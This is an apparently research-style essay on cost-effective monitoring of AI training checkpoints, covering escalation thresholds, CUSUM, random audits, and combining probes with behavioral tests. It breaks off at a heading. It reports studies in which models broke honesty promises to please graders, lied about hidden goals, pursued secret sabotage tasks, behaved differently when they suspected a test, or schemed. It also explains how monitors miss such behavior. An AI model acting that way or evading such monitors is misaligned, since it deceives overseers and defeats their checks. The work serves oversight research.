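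- *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers an evaluation that would be worth triggering. The researchers trained an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 on documents describing what its graders reward. The late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that they reward honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise far less often than before in both cases.

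The o3 study covers only two checkpoints, so it can't show when the change happened. A direct test would measure the activation signal throughout several such runs, set the threshold using some of them, and apply this evaluation to flagged and unflagged checkpoints from the others.

No comparable test appears to exist for pre-training. The 72-question test is a poor source of labels for base models, though Schreiber and Goldstein's unfinished sentences would avoid this problem. A comparable test would also need a set of pre-training runs in which some checkpoints are known to be dangerous. This need is harder to meet, since few developers could afford to produce such a set deliberately.

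## Setting the threshold: missed detections against cost

The third premise of the case for tiering is that developers can set a threshold with known error rates. To choose one sensibly, a developer has to know how often the signal is wrong and how bad each kind of error is. The arithmetic is simple with those numbers, but they are hard to get because dangerous checkpoints are probably rare and nobody evaluates the ones that the signal misses.

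### Expected cost and the escalation rule

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| D | Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | 1% |
| s1 | Signal's sensitivity, the share of dangerous checkpoints it flags | 98.2% or 78% |
| f | Signal's false positive rate | 2.0% |
| c1 | Cost of one signal reading | $12 |
| s2 | Sensitivity of the costly evaluation | 90% |
| c2 | Cost of the costly evaluation | $400 |
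| L | Loss if a dangerous checkpoint goes undetected | $100,000 to $10 million |

The two costs are the earlier estimates for a probe reading and an agent suite on Steerling-8B. The signal's error rates come from Nghiem and colleagues, with 78% for the monitor they moved to full fine-tuning. The other values are assumptions.

The expected cost per checkpoint adds up the reading, the evaluations it triggers and the dangers that get through:

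cost = c1 + c2 × [D × s1 + (1 − D) × f] + L × D × (1 − s1 × s2)

The part in square brackets is the share of checkpoints that the developer escalates. The product s1 × s2 is the share of dangerous checkpoints that both stages catch, if their errors are independent. The formula leaves out the cost incurred when an evaluation wrongly classifies a safe checkpoint as dangerous.

We can use the same quantities to decide about a single checkpoint. Suppose that after seeing the signal, the developer puts the probability of danger at q. Skipping the evaluation has an expected loss of q × L. Running it costs c2 and still leaves an expected loss of q × (1 − s2) × L, because the evaluation can miss the danger too. Running it is therefore worthwhile when c2 is less than q × s2 × L, or

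q > c2 / (s2 × L)

If the only harm from a miss on Steerling's run is that training continues from a bad checkpoint until the next one, the miss wastes 6,700 GPU-hours, or $13,400 at $2 each. The $400 suite is then worth running when the probability of danger is above 3.3%. An assessment that occupied two experts for two weeks would cost $24,000 in staff time alone, which is more than the loss, so no probability of danger would justify it. If a miss cost $10 million instead, the same assessment would be worthwhile above 0.27%.

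Doctors use a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a version in which a patient should accept treatment if the probability of disease exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the product of the treatment's efficacy and the harm of the untreated disease. The paper warns against counting the same risk twice. A developer who set L low because the checkpoint is probably safe would make this mistake, since q already accounts for that probability.

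*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a higher threshold, above which a doctor should treat without further tests. The equivalent for a developer would be to roll back the run or add safeguards without waiting for the evaluation.

The rule requires the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous, which a signal's reading doesn't give directly. For example, Nghiem and colleagues' 6% alarm threshold is a predicted share of misaligned answers, not a 6% chance that the checkpoint is dangerous. Converting a reading into a probability requires calibration data and an estimate of how common dangerous checkpoints are.

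### When 1% of checkpoints are dangerous

Out of 10,000 checkpoints, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe.

| | Sensitivity 98.2% | Sensitivity 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints flagged | 98 | 78 |
| Safe checkpoints flagged | 198 | 198 |
| Share of all checkpoints escalated | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 33% | 28% |
| Dangerous checkpoints caught after evaluation | 88 | 70 |

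Even with the better signal, two-thirds of alarms are false. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, 213 of 218 alarms were real, but 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. The error rates are the same in both cases, and only the share of dangerous checkpoints differs.

The one-third figure is also uncertain because the test had few false alarms. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%. At the low end, 71% of alarms would be real, and at the high end, only 18% would be.

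A two-stage system misses a dangerous checkpoint if either stage misses it. With the weaker signal, 22 of 100 dangerous checkpoints never reach the evaluation, which then misses about 8 of the remaining 78. A better evaluation could recover only those 8, so a developer whose first stage causes most of the misses gains little by spending more on the second.

The problem would be hard to see from the number of alarms, because the weaker signal produces 276 and the stronger one 296, a difference that could easily be chance. It would not have been visible from false alarms either, because the false positive rate in the full fine-tuning test was 2.6% or less.

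The expected costs per checkpoint show how much this matters:

| Rule | L = $100,000 | L = $1 million | L = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never evaluate | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Evaluate every checkpoint | $500 | $1,400 | $10,400 |
| Tier, sensitivity 98.2% | $140 | $1,190 | $11,600 |
| Tier, sensitivity 78% | $320 | $3,000 | $29,800 |

Tiering costs less than evaluating everything as long as a miss costs under about $2.3 million with the better signal, or about $190,000 with the weaker one. For the $24,000 expert assessment, these limits rise to $144 million and $12 million. Tiering is therefore easiest to justify when the evaluation is very expensive and a miss would be bad but not catastrophic.

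### A two-stage filter for messages

The best measurements of the tradeoff in two-stage monitoring come from message filtering. In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. A separate filter model can be expensive. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

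Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes and other classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They tested them on other prompts, including 2,500 that had got harmful responses out of a model during red-teaming. In the two-stage version, a cheap classifier discards prompts that score below a threshold and sends the rest to the largest and most accurate one. The cost is

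total cost = cost of stage one + share of harmless prompts passed on × cost of stage two

The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they make up a negligible share of real traffic. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the large classifier and sends it 5% of harmless prompts, the system costs 5.1% as much as screening everything with the large classifier. The two best first stages were a probe that takes a moving average of its scores along the text and a copy of the model with only its last layer retrained. Each reduced the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Some of the costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

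In some cases, the two stages together did slightly better than the large classifier alone because they produced fewer false positives. The two classifiers made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. The combined system still missed every harmful prompt that either stage missed, but the first stage removed few harmful prompts.

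The study supports the arithmetic of tiering, but it screened messages to a fixed model, not checkpoints. It had thousands of harmful examples for setting a threshold and measuring misses, while a developer monitoring a training run may have none. It also didn't test attackers who target the filter. If a prompt gets past the weak first stage, the stronger second stage never checks it. Checkpoints don't search for such gaps, but a developer who repeatedly discards flagged checkpoints and continues from unflagged ones could select for problems that the signal can't detect.

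### False alarms over a long run

A false positive rate that sounds low for one checkpoint can be high for a whole run. If each safe checkpoint has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 checkpoints is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

To reduce this to 5%, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per checkpoint. If the readings for safe and dangerous checkpoints follow normal distributions with the same spread, raising the threshold enough to reach that rate would cut the signal's sensitivity from 98.2% to about 81%. By the 3/n rule, confirming the rate would take about 6,000 safe checkpoints without a false alarm.

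But checkpoints from one run aren't independent, because each starts from the weights of the last and the monitor uses the same prompts every time. If the readings were perfectly correlated, so that a healthy run set off the alarm at every checkpoint or never did, a 2% rate would mean false alarms in only 2% of runs. If they moved together in blocks of ten, about 18% of runs would have a false alarm. With or without correlation, the average is two false alarms per 100 checkpoints, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs.

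Nghiem and colleagues' five false alarms were concentrated in this way, with none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. If errors were independent and occurred at 2% of checkpoints, the chance of no alarms across the 156 checkpoints in those runs would be only 4%. This is encouraging, but 12 runs are too few to rule out false alarms in up to about 22% of safe runs.

Correlation between readings also affects misses. If a signal with 78% sensitivity misses because of random noise, at least one of two readings will catch a dangerous model 95% of the time. If it misses because the danger lies outside what the probes measure, the second reading will miss it too. Nghiem and colleagues found both patterns. Their late alarms came only one checkpoint after the onset of misalignment, but on Qwen 14B the transferred monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint.

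### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A fixed threshold applied to each reading separately doesn't take earlier readings into account, so a developer might see seven somewhat high readings in a row without any of them triggering an evaluation. Factories have long had the same problem with machines that drift slightly out of adjustment. The Shewhart chart, from the 1920s, compares only the latest measurement with a limit. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations from the target over successive measurements.

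Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the general form of the rule:

new sum = max(0, old sum + ln(probability of this reading after a change / probability before it))

The developer escalates when the sum reaches a threshold H. Readings typical of a safe model lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of them can't hide a later change.

Suppose safe readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the change would raise the average to 1. The logarithm then works out to the reading minus 0.5. With H = 4, a run might look like this:

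| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at checkpoint 7. A single-reading threshold with a 2% false positive rate would be 2.05, and none of these readings reaches it.

Raising H makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. With b = H + 1.166 and the change in this example, it gives

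average readings before a false alarm = 2 × (e^b − b − 1)

average readings to detect a change = 2 × (e^(−b) + b − 1)

The last column of the table shows how long a single-reading threshold would take if it raised false alarms equally often.

| H | Readings before a false alarm | Readings to detect, CUSUM | Readings to detect, single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 12 |
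| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 52 |

CUSUM's advantage grows as the developer demands fewer false alarms, but it mostly disappears for large changes. If the average jumped by 3 standard deviations instead of 1, both methods would take about two readings to detect the change at H = 4.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave this tradeoff a theoretical basis. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he considered all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen length and looked for the one with the shortest average detection delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment and the earlier readings are the most misleading. He proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Xie and colleagues note that later researchers proved a slight variant exactly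 optimal.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. In this example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 readings to the delay, or about 18 if the change is half as large.

These results assume independent readings, a sudden change, and known distributions before and after it. Training runs often violate all three. Even harmless fine-tuning makes activations drift, and CUSUM would add up that drift until it raised an alarm, unless the developer first subtracted the drift expected in a healthy run. The delay is also long for a run with few checkpoints. Eight readings would be a third of Steerling's run and more than half of one of Nghiem and colleagues' runs. Reading a low-compute probe more often would help, but only as far as neighboring readings add new information.

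A Bayesian version connects more directly to the escalation rule. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describe Albert Shiryaev's solution, which stops as soon as the probability that a change has occurred exceeds a fixed level. Suppose that probability starts at 1%, and each of two readings is twice as likely at a dangerous checkpoint as at a safe one. The first reading raises the probability to 2.0% and the second to 3.9%. With the 3.3% threshold from the Steerling example, the developer would escalate after the second reading. But if that reading repeated the first one's error, the true probability would still be 2.0%.

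### How often to take a reading

In 1956, Acheson Duncan showed how to choose a control chart's sample size, sampling interval and control limits together to maximize a process's average net income. Later models include more of the costs. The one that Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use covers sampling, searching for a fault that doesn't exist, finding and fixing a real one, and producing bad output until someone notices.

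The time between readings is a useful addition to the escalation rule, which takes the checkpoints as given. In a much simpler model than Duncan's, a reading costs a, faults start at a rate of r per hour, and each hour of undetected fault costs M. If the developer takes a reading every h hours and each reading catches any fault present, the average fault lasts h/2 hours before detection. The cost per hour is

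a/h + r × M × h/2

which is lowest when

h = √(2a / (r × M))

Steerling's 320 GPUs cost $640 an hour at $2 each. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a problem starts in any 21-hour interval between checkpoints. A probe reading costs $12, plus an average of $8 for following up false alarms with the $400 suite, so a is $20 and the best interval is about 11 hours. If the suite ran on a schedule instead, the best interval would be 51 hours. The best interval grows with the square root of a, so an evaluation that costs 20 times as much should run about 4.5 times less often.

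Two assumptions in this literature fit AI training poorly. Yang and Yang (2004), in *Economic statistical process control for over-adjusted process mean*, point out that economic designs since Duncan generally assume that the search after an alarm is perfect. For a checkpoint, this would mean setting s2 to 100%. The second assumption is that adjusting a process that was working properly does no harm, whereas Yang and Yang include that harm. A developer who changes a healthy training run after a false alarm could introduce a problem or discard good work.

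The standard cost formulas may also be unreliable for CUSUM, which carries information over from earlier readings. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) disputes the use of the popular Lorenzen and Vance formula for charts of this kind, and Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay's model is built on that formula.

Their approach minimizes cost and detection delay together, while limiting how often false alarms may occur and how long detection may take. When nobody can credibly put a dollar value on a miss, a developer could similarly set a maximum acceptable miss rate and look for the cheapest rule that meets it. The developer would still have to show that the rule meets the limit.

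### Finding the misses with random audits

A developer who evaluates only flagged checkpoints learns which alarms were false but not which dangers the signal missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
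|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found in that group represent about 50. Scaling up the cancers found in the abnormal group in the same way gives 67. The scan's sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

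If the developer evaluates only flagged checkpoints, every dangerous checkpoint it finds will be one the signal flagged, so the signal's sensitivity will appear to be 100% no matter how many the signal missed.

The remedy is to evaluate a random sample of unflagged checkpoints. If n audits find no dangerous checkpoints, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the share of unflagged checkpoints that are dangerous. Suppose that, of the 10,000 checkpoints, evaluations have confirmed that 98 of the flagged ones are dangerous, and audits of the 9,704 unflagged ones find none.

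| Clean audits | Unflagged checkpoints that could be dangerous | Sensitivity is at least | Cost at $400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 25% | $40,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 50% | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 77% | $400,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 91% | $1.2 million |

Showing that the signal catches at least 91% of dangers would cost ten times as much as evaluating all 296 flagged checkpoints. The table also assumes that audits catch every danger. If they catch only 90%, the developer needs a ninth more audits.

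A single missed case can change the estimated sensitivity a great deal. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the estimate from 77% to 87%. In their simulations, a study that verified 10% of its 5,000 patients measured a test's accuracy about as precisely as a study that verified all of its 100 patients.

Audits are much better at revealing that a monitor has stopped working altogether. Dangerous checkpoints tend to come in long stretches, because a misaligned model often stays misaligned. If half the checkpoints in a run are dangerous and the signal flags none of them, five random audits have a 97% chance of including at least one dangerous checkpoint. A developer should therefore spread a small audit budget over many runs, with a few audits in each.

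Auditing checkpoints more often when their readings are just below the threshold may find more of the missed detections. The developer then has to record each checkpoint's chance of being audited and weight the results by the inverse of that chance, so a dangerous checkpoint that had a 5% chance counts as 20. Some audits should still go to checkpoints with the lowest readings, because a danger that doesn't move the signal at all would appear there.

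### Choosing a threshold without a dangerous run

Setting the threshold is hardest for a developer that has never seen the danger it wants to detect, but it can still do so using only safe runs. According to *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006), most research on detecting changes takes a similar approach. Researchers fix how often false alarms may occur when nothing has changed, then try to minimize the delay in detecting every possible change.

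With 500 readings from safe checkpoints, for example, the developer could set the threshold just below the tenth highest, for a false positive rate of 2%. It could also start from its budget. If it can afford one unnecessary evaluation in a 24-checkpoint run, it can accept a rate of about 4%. Either method gives the developer a rough estimate of what the monitor will cost, but not of how many unsafe checkpoints it will miss. The safe readings also have to come from runs that resemble the monitored run in length, training method and starting model.

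A developer can estimate the monitor's sensitivity by deliberately training a model to misbehave and testing the monitor on the resulting dangerous checkpoints. This estimate applies to the staged danger, and a real danger might produce different probe readings. Mei reverses the usual problem by requiring a certain detection delay for one specified change and then minimizing false alarms. A developer could apply this to its staged runs by requiring the monitor to catch all of them promptly and accepting the resulting false alarm rate. This makes sense when the evaluation takes few resources to run.

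The cost formula also shows how good the signal has to be. Tiering costs less than evaluating everything only when the signal's miss rate is below

(c2 × (1 − share escalated) − c1) / (D × s2 × L)

Using the same values as before, with 3% of checkpoints escalated, this gives:

| Loss from a miss | Sensitivity needed | Dangerous test cases needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 58% | 6 |
| $1 million | 95.8% | 72 |
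| $10 million | 99.6% | about 720 |

The last column gives the number of independent dangerous cases the signal would have to catch, without a miss, to demonstrate the required sensitivity with 95% confidence. Nghiem and colleagues had 217 dangerous checkpoints from only 24 runs. If each run counts as one independent case, catching all 24 would rule out only miss rates above about 12%.

Using a monitoring signal to decide when to run full evaluations is reasonable for routine problems, where a developer can collect or create enough examples to measure the miss rate and can tolerate a miss. For a catastrophic danger that nobody has yet observed, developers can measure the false positive rate but not the miss rate, so they should keep running full evaluations on a fixed schedule, whatever the signal shows.

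## Whether the three approaches replace or complement one another

A developer with one working signal can put more resources into it or add a second signal. The second is worth adding if it detects dangerous checkpoints that the first would still miss with those extra resources.

One measurement replaces another if adding the second to the first does not reduce the number of dangerous checkpoints missed at the same budget. Two measurements complement each other if each detects some dangerous checkpoints that the other misses. A pair can meet both definitions, because the second measurement may detect a few more dangerous checkpoints but use so much of the budget that the developer would detect more by lowering the first one's threshold instead.

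### Two signals that each miss 20%

Suppose two signals each miss 20% of dangerous checkpoints and flag 2% of safe ones. The developer can escalate when either signal fires, or only when both do.

| Rule | Independent errors: missed | Independent errors: false alarms | Coinciding errors: missed | Coinciding errors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Either signal | 4% | 4% | 20% | 2% |
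| Both signals | 36% | 0.04% | 20% | 2% |

Suppose two signals each miss 20% of dangerous checkpoints and raise equally many false alarms, and the developer runs the expensive evaluation when either one fires. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same checkpoints, the pair still misses 20%. The worst case is when they also raise false alarms on different checkpoints, because the developer then runs twice as many unnecessary evaluations without catching any more dangerous checkpoints.

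Real signals will usually fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between the misses,

share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16 × r

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second signal barely helps. The two signals together miss 12% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 20% for one signal, but the developer could cut one signal's misses to about 13% by lowering its threshold until it has the same 4% false alarm rate. This assumes that readings for safe and dangerous checkpoints follow normal distributions with the same spread. Above a correlation of about 0.54, lowering the threshold works better than adding the second signal.

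*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which combined two monitors on a small language task, gives the general rule that raising an alarm when either monitor fires helps if they miss different things, while requiring both to fire helps if they raise different false alarms. For deciding when to run an evaluation, an alarm from either monitor is usually the more sensible trigger, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary evaluation. A developer deciding whether to discard a week of training might reasonably wait for both.

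### What each family can miss

Behavioral tests miss whatever the testers fail to elicit. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. Behavioral tests can also miss behavior that a model suppresses because it recognizes the test.

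Probes can detect some properties that the output doesn't show, but only those that someone chose to probe for. The LLC isn't limited to properties chosen in advance, but a change in it doesn't show what the danger is.

| Danger at the checkpoint | Behavioral suite | Probe battery | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new hacking skill | Can catch it, with enough elicitation | Trait probes would probably miss it | Might change; untested |
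| A lie that reads exactly like an honest answer | Misses it if the testers don't know the truth | Can catch it with a suitable probe | Untested |
| Misbehavior that stops during tests | Underestimates it | Might catch it | Untested |
| A danger nobody has thought of | Catches it only by luck | Catches it only by luck | Might change, without identifying it |

In principle, the LLC is the best complement to the other two approaches because it could respond to the danger in the last row, but it currently fails the same-budget test. One of the larger LLC estimates for Steerling-8B takes about as much compute as an automated agent suite, and nobody has shown that the LLC detects any danger the suite would miss. A developer with money left over would do better to spend it on more varied behavioral tests.

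### What probes add to monitors that read text

The evidence for combining probes with behavioral measurements is much stronger, though most of it concerns messages or agents' actions, not checkpoints. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared pairs of classifiers for detecting attempts to get harmful help from a model. A probe combined with a small text classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes both combinations look better than they should, but this doesn't obviously explain why the pair with a probe gained more.

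In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect an agent working on a hidden task. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, labeled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false. They then gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second one. After each action, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. They ran the probe on the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two outputs as the score.

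For the largest Qwen model, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor given only the agent's actions. The gap was much wider when the thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless steps. One type of probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in sabotage runs than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. The advantage may differ for a developer, because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data and the text monitors had no access to the agents' private reasoning. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the monitors' misses overlap.

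A second experiment shows more directly that the approaches can miss different cases. Two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denials were lies. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and it was impossible to tell from the text which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

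A simpler measurement may also do this job. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had been truthful and compared the probabilities they assigned to admitting and denying the lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. It needs no training data, so by the definition above it could replace the probe for this purpose.

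One of the eight models steered customers toward a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions identified them as enterprise customers. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the model's lies about this goal at a 2% false positive rate, but it flagged only 2% of the same denials when the instructions identified the user as a free-tier customer. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the probe was working correctly. But a developer who tested only free-tier conversations would miss the danger with either a probe or a behavioral test.

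The two families share this blind spot, and the LLC could share it too, because its value depends on the text used to compute the loss. If all three measurements use the same narrow set of prompts, they could therefore all miss the same things. Varying the prompts may take fewer resources than adding another family as a way to make the misses differ.

Earlier comparisons of probes and text monitors had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several studies, including Parrack and colleagues (2025), in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, and one in which internal methods gave no advantage to an AI agent auditing models for misalignment. After a competition on detecting deception, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, concluded that text monitors had performed much better than it expected. They could use the context of a long transcript in ways that probes couldn't,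 while probes used outside their training setting sometimes picked up signals irrelevant to the conversation. This is a good reason to combine the two, and it makes it less likely that probes will replace behavioral tests.

### When an alarm is followed by a clean evaluation

The fourth premise of the case for tiering is that the expensive evaluation confirms what the signal flags. If the signal fires and the evaluation finds nothing, the alarm may have been false, the problem may not have been measurable yet, or the evaluation may have missed it.

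The more often the evaluation catches real dangers, the more a clean result should reassure the developer. In the earlier example, where 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, 33% of alarms from the better signal were real. The table shows the chance that a flagged checkpoint is dangerous despite a clean result. It assumes that the two stages make independent errors and that the evaluation never labels a safe checkpoint dangerous.

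| Share of dangers the evaluation catches | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 0% | 33% |

Even the best case, 5%, is above the 3.3% at which running a $400 suite on Steerling was worthwhile. A second evaluation could therefore be worthwhile too, but only if it would catch something the first missed. Repeating the same test would add very little if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes that test.

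A probe calibrated against a behavioral test tends to miss what the test misses. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor to predict the results of a 72-question behavioral test. If a model had hidden its misalignment from that test, its checkpoints would have counted as safe in the calibration data, and the monitor would have learned to ignore the activations that revealed the misalignment. To complement the test, a probe needs labels from another source, such as models that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal.

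### How much evaluation awareness distorts the result

Evaluation awareness is the best-documented reason to distrust a clean result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) states that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), this awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

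It is harder to say how much awareness changes behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, the measured rate would fall from 39% to 36% in a test that aroused suspicion in a fifth of episodes, and to 27% in one that aroused it in four-fifths.

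But suspicion may not have caused the difference. The tasks that looked most artificial might also have been the easiest to handle safely. Suspicion can even make a model act less safely. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response. It then guessed that the evaluation called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

Experiments that manipulate awareness would be more convincing, but their findings also conflict. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning about being in an evaluation reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another, which found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. The same paper also cites evidence that recognizing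 a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to a clean result, but it can use a probe to look for signs of awareness of being tested in its own evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it tested distinguished evaluation from deployment internally at some layers. A developer could run a probe for that distinction during the expensive evaluation and give less weight to a clean result if the probe's score was high. This might work even if the model never mentioned the test in its reasoning.

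The developer could also switch to an evaluation that is harder to recognize for the second attempt, using Li and colleagues' benchmark, which measures how easily models can identify individual evaluations. Or the developer could adjust the model's activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it acted as it would with real users. This is less certain to work on a model that had learned to recognize tests by itself.

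Searching transcripts for mentions of testing will probably become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This would make both text monitors and behavioral tests less reliable, which strengthens the case for at least one measurement that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

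### Problems visible only partway through training

The timing of an evaluation can also determine what it misses. Apollo Research's July 2026 post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is competently covert, meaning it avoids obvious misbehavior while its developers can oversee it effectively. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for people to work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

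A model that has just begun to scheme may not yet meet both conditions, while the finished model might. If so, an evaluation partway through training would complement one at the end, even if both used the same tests. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain. It would make evaluation during training an established practice even if the advantage were only plausible. It also acknowledges that scheming might emerge without being detectable at any point.

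With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The released version schemed half as often when given no particular goal, but the researchers found no significant difference when they strongly urged the model to pursue one. So an earlier checkpoint can show more of a problem than the final one. The comparison doesn't establish whether later training removed some of the tendency to scheme or taught the model to hide it, and these call for opposite responses.

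Apollo points out that such work can run in parallel with training, but it still takes compute and staff time. A two-week assessment of Steerling could also finish too late to save much of the run, though the developer could use the result to decide whether to release the model.

The post also suggests a good use for an imperfect signal. An outside assessor and a developer could use it to pick two neighboring checkpoints with markedly different propensities, then examine only the training data used between them. A probe or short test could find such pairs with little compute. It wouldn't need to establish that either checkpoint was dangerous, because the data might explain the change, for example by showing whether one faulty dataset had taught the behavior or many environments had rewarded it. The LLC could in principle also help by marking when something changed.

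Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announces a trial of this kind of work inside a developer. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, assessing models during training, evaluation and internal use. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether evaluations can bring out such behavior, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question bears directly on Apollo's argument about timing.

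### How acting on alarms can weaken the signal

An alarm is useful only if the developer acts on it, but each action makes the signal a little less informative about the resulting model. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate checkpoints have a problem, and the signal flags 16 of those 20 with no false alarms. If the developer discards the flagged checkpoints, 84 remain, of which 4 have the problem. The share with the problem has fallen from 20% to about 5%, but the signal can't detect any of the remaining cases, so the absence of an alarm is no longer evidence that a checkpoint is safe.

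Repairs can have a similar effect. A developer who sees bad behavior might fix the faulty reward that caused it, or might add training examples of better behavior. The second approach could remove the problem or merely the visible sign of it. If each repair has an independent 10% chance of hiding the problem, the chance that ten repairs hide at least one is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The signal would look equally healthy whether or not this had happened. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* makes this point about the whole process of training and repair. Each response can be reasonable, but together they form an optimization process that favors models without visible warning signs. Apollo is most concerned about signals that developers say they don't train on, such as the model's written reasoning. A developer who repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning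 is doing something very close to training on it.

Apollo proposes that developers keep a record of what they observed at each such point and how they responded, and share it with outside reviewers. This would take relatively little work and reveal less confidential information than sharing training data. But nobody yet knows how many repairs are too many, so reviewers would have no standard to apply.

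A few repairs probably do limited damage. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, so the models were rewarded or penalized for what they wrote there. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use that reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and it continues to avoid grading it.

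### Training directly against a probe

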